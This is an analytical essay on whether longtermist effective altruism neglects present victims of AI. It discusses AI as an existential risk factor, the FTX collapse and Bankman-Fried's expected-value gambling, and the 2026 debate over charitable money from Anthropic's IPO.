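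In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) trace specific links from present AI to catastrophe. They use Ord's idea of a risk factor, something that makes a catastrophe more likely, or harder to respond to, without being one itself. A war between great powers, for example, might not end humanity, but it could lead governments to build worse weapons. They argue that AI is already a risk factor because it changes who holds power. Face recognition and predictive policing give states more control over citizens, and rivalry between states over AI gives them a reason to neglect safety. Large technology companies can also resist regulation. When Australia proposed in 2021 to make platforms pay for news, Facebook restricted what Australian news outlets could do on its site, and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine.

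Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen present this as a hypothesis and do not estimate how much any of these links adds to the risk. Some links are more plausible than others. A government used to tracking its citizens' faces would be better equipped to impose the lasting tyranny that Greaves and MacAskill fear. One wrongful arrest in Detroit adds almost nothing to the risk of such a tyranny, but a legal limit on how police use facial recognition software might help to prevent one.

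Brauner and Chan, in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, also argue that dealing with AI's current problems could help prevent extinction. The most practical support for this is the overlap in the laws both camps want. Bristow and colleagues report that researchers on present harms and on extinction risk both distrust the companies' promises and favour many of the same regulations. If a rule let outside inspectors examine a model, they could find racial bias and dangerous capabilities in the same inspection, provided they were told to look for both.

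But longtermists who help present victims for this reason value the help for its effect on the future, the attitude Kessler objects to. They would also help some victims and leave out others. Limits on police surveillance might reduce the chance of a permanent dictatorship, so a longtermist could fund lawsuits like Williams's. Paying the Kenyan labellers properly would do very little to keep humanity alive, so someone who cared about present harms only as risk factors would have no reason to fund it.

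## What the collapse of FTX did to the argument

In 2022, longtermists had more money to give away than ever before, and much of it came from Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. 80,000 Hours, a careers service for effective altruists, introduced him on its podcast as the biggest single source of funding committed to effective altruist and longtermist projects. He was under arrest by the end of the year. Critics who had long imagined longtermists sacrificing living people for the sake of the future could then point to FTX's customers, whose deposits Bankman-Fried had taken.

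### The Future Fund and the missing deposits

In 2012 MacAskill had lunch with Bankman-Fried, then a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and encouraged him to "earn to give", which means taking a highly paid job to donate much of the income. Bankman-Fried joined the trading firm Jane Street, then founded his own trading firm, Alameda Research, in 2017 and FTX in 2019. Kessler writes that Bankman-Fried turned increasingly to longtermist causes as his fortune grew.

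He and his colleagues launched the FTX Future Fund in February 2022. Beckstead ran it, and MacAskill advised it on grants. By September it had committed about $160 million, some of it to AI safety research and to training new researchers. FTX also gave $6.5 million to Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety. That September the fund offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for arguments that greatly changed its estimates about AI. One of those estimates was a 15% chance that artificial general intelligence, if built by 2070, would lead to an existential catastrophe.

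Bankman-Fried's largest investment in AI was commercial. FTX and Alameda put about $500 million into Anthropic, more than three times the total the Future Fund had committed.

On 2 November 2022 CoinDesk reported that much of Alameda's wealth consisted of a digital token that FTX had issued. Customers rushed to withdraw their money, but FTX could not pay them because Alameda had been using their deposits. On 10 November the Future Fund's staff resigned, warning that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of the grants it had promised. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day.

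According to Protos' *Sam Bankman-Fried needs favor from Trump after failed appeal*, the court found that FTX's customers lost more than $8 billion, its investors $1.7 billion and Alameda's lenders $1.3 billion. A Manhattan jury convicted Bankman-Fried in November 2023 on two counts of fraud and five of conspiracy. In March 2024 Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison and ordered him to forfeit $11 billion.

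A federal appeals court upheld Bankman-Fried's conviction and sentence in June 2026 (McGreevy, *Convicted crypto fraudster seeking Trump pardon loses bid*, 2026). He asked the Supreme Court on 10 September to review the case, and the government's reply was due on 16 November (EconoTimes, *Bankman-Fried's $11.02 Billion Forfeiture Stands Apart From FTX Payouts*, 2026). He has also asked President Trump for a pardon. Trump had said in January that he did not plan to grant one (Mediaite, *Sam Bankman-Fried's Crypto Fraud Appeal Denied*).

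### Double or nothing at 51%

Ten months before the collapse, Bankman-Fried discussed his ethics with the economist Tyler Cowen in *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* (Conversations with Tyler, 2022). He agreed that he was a fairly pure Benthamite utilitarian, someone who judges acts by the total happiness they produce. He also felt "very strongly" that such a person should be risk-neutral about social welfare, judging gambles only by their expected value.

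Cowen then described a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth elsewhere and a 49% chance that everything disappears, and asked whether Bankman-Fried would play it and keep playing, double or nothing. Bankman-Fried wanted to assume that the two Earths would not interact, and he wondered how anyone could know the odds, but he agreed to treat the case as a pure hypothetical. When Cowen suggested that repeated play would end with nothing left, Bankman-Fried replied that it might lead instead to "an enormously valuable existence". Puck later summarised this as a willingness to flip the coin for ever. Bankman-Fried never quite said so, but he did not refuse either time Cowen gave him the chance.

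Each bet multiplies the expected value by 0.51 × 2 = 1.02. The table starts with one Earth and shows what happens if the player keeps staking everything.

| Number of bets | Expected number of Earths | Chance that anything is left | Earths left if every bet succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.02 | 51% | 2 |
| 10 | 1.22 | 0.12% | 1,024 |
| 50 | 2.69 | about 1 in 400 trillion | about 1,100 trillion |

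After ten bets the expected value has risen by 22%, but all of it comes from a 1 in 840 chance of having 1,024 Earths. A player who never stops is certain to lose everything, so playing for ever has an expected value of zero, and even a risk-neutral person should reject it. Yet whatever number of bets she settles on, one more would have a higher expected value, so maximising expected value never gives her a reason to stop, which she must do to end up with the enormously valuable existence Bankman-Fried spoke of.

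Professional gamblers avoid ruin by staking only part of their money. In 1956 the physicist John Kelly worked out what share of a fortune to stake on each bet so that it grows fastest over many bets. If a bet has a 51% chance of doubling the stake and otherwise loses it, that share is 2%. A gambler who follows this rule and loses ten times in a row still has 82% of her money, but ten such bets raise the expected value of her fortune by only 0.4%.

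Bankman-Fried thought Kelly's formula too cautious for himself. On Twitter in December 2020, he considered a bet that gives someone with $100,000 a 10% chance of winning 10,000 times her stake. Under the formula, she would stake about $10,000, but he said he would probably stake $50,000. He reasoned that a person who spends money on herself gets less from her second million than from her first, whereas a donor can go on doing good with each extra million. That is roughly true of a donor who provides a small share of a charity's income, but much less true of one who provides most of it, because a sudden loss can close the charity, as some of the Future Fund's grantees discovered.

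Another exchange with Cowen bears more directly on how Bankman-Fried regarded living people. Cowen said it is cheaper to persuade people to have more children than to extend lives, so a utilitarian should not spend much on life extension. Bankman-Fried agreed, and said this was why he was not much drawn to life-extension research. He was less sure about paying people to have children. When Cowen asked where he would give his next million dollars, he chose pandemic preparedness, which would protect people already alive. But when Cowen asked which implications of utilitarianism he would refuse to accept, he named none.

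### Whether expected value led to the fraud

The best evidence that Bankman-Fried's philosophy mattered comes from Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda, had dated him and pleaded guilty to fraud herself. She testified that he called himself a utilitarian and thought that attempts to justify rules against lying and stealing within utilitarianism did not work. She also recalled him saying he would accept a coin flip that might destroy the world if winning made it more than twice as good. At sentencing, Kaplan treated this attitude as the recurring theme of the case. That month, Cowen's blog, Marginal Revolution, reposted the 2022 exchange under the title *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization* (2024).

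A simplified version of the bet shows how this reasoning could lead someone to fraud. Suppose a founder expects to give away $10 billion if he stays honest. If he secretly stakes $8 billion of customers' deposits, he has a 51% chance of having $20 billion to give away and a 49% chance of losing both his fortune and the deposits. His expected donations rise by $0.2 billion to $10.2 billion, but his customers lose 0.49 × $8 billion = $3.92 billion in expectation, so the bet is terrible if every dollar counts equally.

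Effective altruists think that some dollars do more good than others. If a donated dollar does more than about 20 times as much good as a dollar in a customer's account, the extra $0.2 billion in donations outweighs the customers' losses. Many in the movement believe that a dollar does at least 100 times as much good for the world's poorest people as for someone in a rich country. On Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate, the ratio for AI safety would be vastly larger. The customers' losses count for little in this calculation for the same reason that wrongful arrests do, though here a donor who cares only about global poverty could reach the same result.

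The calculation leaves out other possible harms of failure, including prison, ruined colleagues, canceled grants and lasting distrust of every cause the founder supported. Those harms probably make the fraud a mistake even by utilitarian standards, so defenders can fairly say that Bankman-Fried misused expected value. But the person tempted to cheat is also the one estimating his chances of getting caught. Kaplan said that Bankman-Fried had known he was committing crimes and regretted only making a bad bet on the likelihood of discovery.

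Other evidence suggests that philosophy had little to do with the fraud. The Future Fund's $160 million equals about 2% of the customers' losses. Alameda used deposits to repay lenders and buy stakes in other companies, and Bankman-Fried and his colleagues spent customers' money on political donations and property in the Bahamas. John Ray, who took over FTX in bankruptcy, told Congress that it was "old-fashioned embezzlement". Bernard Madoff stole even more without being a longtermist. Bankman-Fried has never offered the greater good as an excuse, because he denies committing fraud.

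A few days after the collapse, Sam Bankman-Fried told the Vox journalist Kelsey Piper in private messages that his talk of ethics had been largely, though not entirely, a front. He later said he meant the way companies advertise their good behaviour. The New Republic treats the messages as an admission that his altruism served only to make a scramble for wealth and power look noble. If so, critics can't easily blame the fraud on his altruism, since he would not have stolen for a cause he was only pretending to serve. They could still say that his professed altruism led other people to trust him.

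Ellison's testimony and the use of the money are compatible. Bankman-Fried may have taken deposits to save his business, as many fraudsters do, while holding a moral theory that gave him no firm reason not to. That makes expected-value reasoning a plausible contributing cause, but nobody can show that someone with more conventional moral views would have behaved better in his position.

The fate of the money shows how far a calculation of outcomes can differ from a judgement about wrongs. FTX's estate sold its Anthropic shares in 2024 for about $1.3 billion, and it has repaid most customers their dollar balances with interest. The estate valued those balances at November 2022 prices, so someone who had held one bitcoin was due about $20,000 when a bitcoin cost more than $60,000. If the estate had been able to keep the shares, everyone might have been better off. KSL's *Anthropic's record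 IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* puts Anthropic's value at $1.5 trillion when it went public in November 2026, and even a 2% stake would then have been worth $30 billion.

None of this persuaded the courts. Kaplan said that a thief who bets stolen money in Las Vegas and wins does not deserve a shorter sentence for repaying it from the winnings. The appeals court likewise held that it did not matter whether Bankman-Fried could have repaid his customers in full, according to Law360's *2nd Circ. Backs Bankman-Fried's 25-Year Fraud Conviction*.

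### From thought experiments to customers

Before November 2022, critics who argued that longtermists might harm living people relied on invented examples, such as the nuclear strike on Germany. Defenders could answer that nobody was proposing such things. After FTX collapsed, critics could name real victims, such as Sunil Kavuri, a customer from London who told the court at sentencing that he had lived through the FTX nightmare every day for almost two years.

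The collapse of FTX supports the fear that people who think in expected values will harm others when the prize seems large enough. Kavuri's case adds little to the complaint that longtermism puts present victims last. AI had not harmed him, and he did not lose his savings because a donor had ranked him below future generations.

On 30 November 2022, less than three weeks after the bankruptcy, *Wired* published an essay by Gebru, *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of "AI Safety"*. According to a summary in the online catalogue of We Count, a Canadian project on inclusive design, the essay is about how the movement has influenced AI research and created a race to develop harmful systems. This criticism concerns the movement's priorities and what its money builds, so it would stand even if Bankman-Fried had earned his money honestly. His accounts lend it some support, since he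 put far more into a company building advanced models than into all the Future Fund's causes together. But an investor expects a return on shares, so the comparison does not show which cause he thought more important.

Other critics use FTX to question the judgement of people who warn about AI. In March 2023 *Time* reported that former Alameda employees had warned leaders of the movement, including MacAskill and Beckstead, about Bankman-Fried's conduct years before the collapse. Some of the same leaders ask the public to take their estimates of AI risk seriously. If they misjudged a man they had known for years, readers have some reason to doubt their judgement about AI systems that do not yet exist. This doubt does not extend to everyone who is worried about AI, since most of the researchers in the 2024 survey had nothing to do with FTX.

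In *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, Torres (2026) goes further and accuses MacAskill and others of deliberately lying about how modestly Bankman-Fried lived. They helped spread the image of a frugal billionaire while he flew on private jets and lived in a $35 million penthouse. They may have repeated a flattering story without checking it, which would be negligent rather than dishonest, but the story was false and encouraged people to trust him.

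### What effective altruists said and changed

On the day of the bankruptcy, MacAskill wrote on Twitter that he was outraged if Bankman-Fried had misused customers' money, and that anyone responsible had entirely abandoned the principles of effective altruism. To show that these principles were not new, he cited his own warnings in *What We Owe the Future* against doing harm for the greater good. He also cited Ord's plea in *The Precipice* for people who work on existential risk to act with integrity, because one person without it could damage the whole cause.

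These passages are genuine, and MacAskill published his three months before the collapse. But Torres points to an earlier paper in which MacAskill defended earning to give even at what he called "immoral organizations". He argued that if you turn down a job at a harmful company, somebody else will usually take it, so working there and donating your salary adds little harm and much good. This argument doesn't support fraud, since no one else would have taken the deposits if Bankman-Fried had left them alone. Still, someone used to offsetting harm with donations may find it easier to excuse going further, and MacAskill's rule relies on each person to notice when they are doing so.

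Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell who was then helping to run Open Philanthropy, had warned of the danger in September 2022. In his essay "EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous", he argued that anyone who tries to maximise one thing will tend to sacrifice everything else. That might be acceptable if they were sure they had chosen the right thing, but he thought effective altruists were far too confused about what is good to be sure. In his view, the movement had stayed out of serious trouble mainly because its members were moderate and did not follow its central idea all the way.

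This prediction was very good, but it is an awkward defence. If the members' moderation was what protected other people, critics are right to worry about the idea itself, especially once somebody rich and immoderate adopts it.

After FTX collapsed, 80,000 Hours added a note on 17 November 2022 to its interview with Bankman-Fried, which had held him up as a positive example: "To say the least, we no longer endorse that." Effective Ventures, the parent body of several of the movement's best-known organisations, hired the law firm Mintz to investigate. Effective Ventures reported that Mintz had found no evidence that anyone there knew of the fraud, but it did not publish the firm's full findings. Beckstead and MacAskill left its boards in 2023, and it began to turn its projects into independent organisations. It also agreed to pay FTX's estate about $27 million, the amount it had received from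 FTX and its foundation in 2022.

Independent boards and better checks on donors could leave the movement better prepared for another FTX, but they don't affect which causes an honest donor should choose.

### Whether a limit on means answers a complaint about priorities

A donor can obey a rule against harming people for the greater good and still put present victims last. If Bankman-Fried had run FTX honestly and given $8 billion of his own money to AI safety, he would have stolen from nobody, and nothing in MacAskill's or Karnofsky's warnings would have required him to give a dollar to the Kenyan labellers.

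The New Republic has a better example of the complaint about priorities. It describes a hypothetical charity that spends $10,000 a week helping former prisoners into work, and an effective altruist who objects that the money could save up to eight children a week from malaria. The estimate of eight counts only the price of bed nets. At Greaves and MacAskill's $4,000 per life, the money would save two or three children. The comparison still favors the children, and no one has deceived or robbed the former prisoners. A promise never to commit fraud therefore doesn't answer the complaint, so a defender must argue that the children have the stronger claim.

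Moral limits on the means people may use do affect priorities once someone has broken them. At $4,000 per life, the $27 million that Effective Ventures agreed to pay the FTX estate could have saved more than 6,000 children. Most people would think Effective Ventures was not entitled to make that calculation, because the money belonged first to the people Bankman-Fried had cheated. The estate could have sued, so the payment is weak evidence of anyone's moral motives. But the same principle applies to some people whom AI has harmed. If a company has wronged its data labellers, its founders should compensate them before giving the profits to charity, even if funding research on extinction would do more good.

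Such limits protect FTX's customers only if longtermists refuse to weigh them against the good that stolen money could do. Suppose a donor thinks enough good can justify theft, but counts a theft as being as bad as a million deaths. On Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate, $1 billion spent on AI safety saves 10^19 lives in expectation. That would far outweigh the theft, even if the donor counted it as being as bad as a billion deaths.

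Greaves and MacAskill come close to this when they restrict their claim about duties to choices that break no serious moral constraint. MacAskill also says that calculations in favour of doing harm are almost never correct in practice. This is weaker, because a confident person can always believe he has found the exception. According to Ellison, Bankman-Fried had considered utilitarian justifications for ordinary honesty and rejected them.

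### The dispute in 2026

FTX has remained part of the case against effective altruism, but the movement's loudest opponents in 2026 are in the US administration, which fears that effective altruists will slow AI down. The Pentagon posted the slogan "Americanism, not Effective Altruism", which, according to The New Republic, started an open conflict between the movement and the White House. The secretary of war called the movement "defective altruism". The administration had already quarrelled with Anthropic over the company's refusal to let the military use its models for some purposes.

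Gebru and the Pentagon attack the same movement for nearly opposite reasons. Gebru says it encourages companies to build harmful systems, while the administration thinks it hinders their development. A victory for the administration, which has already scrapped Biden's civil-rights rules on AI, would not help people with complaints like Robert Williams's.

The New Republic, criticizing from the left, grants that effective altruists with some humility often fund worthy projects, but argues that their method inclines them to defer to a chosen elite, excuse concentrated wealth and disregard other people's wellbeing. As evidence, it says Bankman-Fried appears to have persuaded himself that he could buy the island nation of Nauru as a refuge where selected effective altruists would survive an apocalypse. The plan comes from a lawsuit by FTX's estate, which attributed it to a memo between his brother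 Gabriel and an official of FTX's foundation. It is still a startling example of people close to FTX's money planning to save members of their own movement.

*The Economist* took a more favourable view in a leader, which the Hindustan Times ran in India as *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*. It calls the movement "admirable, but dangerous" and credits its members with foreseeing how fast AI would advance. It also says they probably accelerated the technology they feared by helping to start OpenAI and Anthropic. Gebru had made a similar argument four years earlier.

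The leader's main objections are the familiar ones about unreliable sums, small chances of extinction and the dignity of the individual. It illustrates the last with the French Revolution and Lenin, then concedes that effective altruists are unlikely to bring back the guillotine. FTX would have been a closer comparison. Bankman-Fried could harm his customers without a revolution because he held their deposits and too few people checked what he did with them. That supports the leader's final worry, about a small group who believe that only they can be trusted with AI.

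Talking Points Memo, an American political site, finds the popular versions of effective altruism, rationalism and longtermism absurd, and says the number of people from those circles who are warning about AI gives it pause. But it adds that this absurdity doesn't show that AI is safe. Likewise, the collapse of FTX is not evidence about whether engineers can control advanced AI.

The dispute is now largely about money. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, and KSL reports that its seven founders have said they will give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offering price. That is about 1,000 times what philanthropists spent on AI safety in 2024. Two months earlier, Torres had warned that the sale would bring effective altruism billions of dollars, and had presented Bankman-Fried as the clearest example of what the movement produces. The day after the listing,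 the columnist Stock (2026) wrote about the subject in *Effective Altruism's big payday*, as did Shultz (2026) in *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*. Shultz describes the newly rich employees as convinced effective altruists, secret ones, or people at least curious about the movement, and does not think their wealth is a good thing.

Torres overstates the case in calling Anthropic "basically an EA organization". Shultz names Amazon, Google and Microsoft among Anthropic's largest private investors. Dagens PS' *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*, a Swedish report, says just over 60 current and former employees have pledged at least 10% of their income through Giving What We Can. But a few founders with $112 billion to give away could shape whole fields of research, whatever their colleagues believe.

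Dagens PS adds that the founders made their promises voluntarily and can withdraw them. Many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, so it is too early to know which causes will benefit. Peter Singer, whose writings influenced many of these donors, told KSL that this was a once-in-a-lifetime chance to reduce extreme poverty. If the donors follow his advice, the charge that effective altruists neglect living people will become harder to sustain, even if little of the money reaches anyone AI has harmed.
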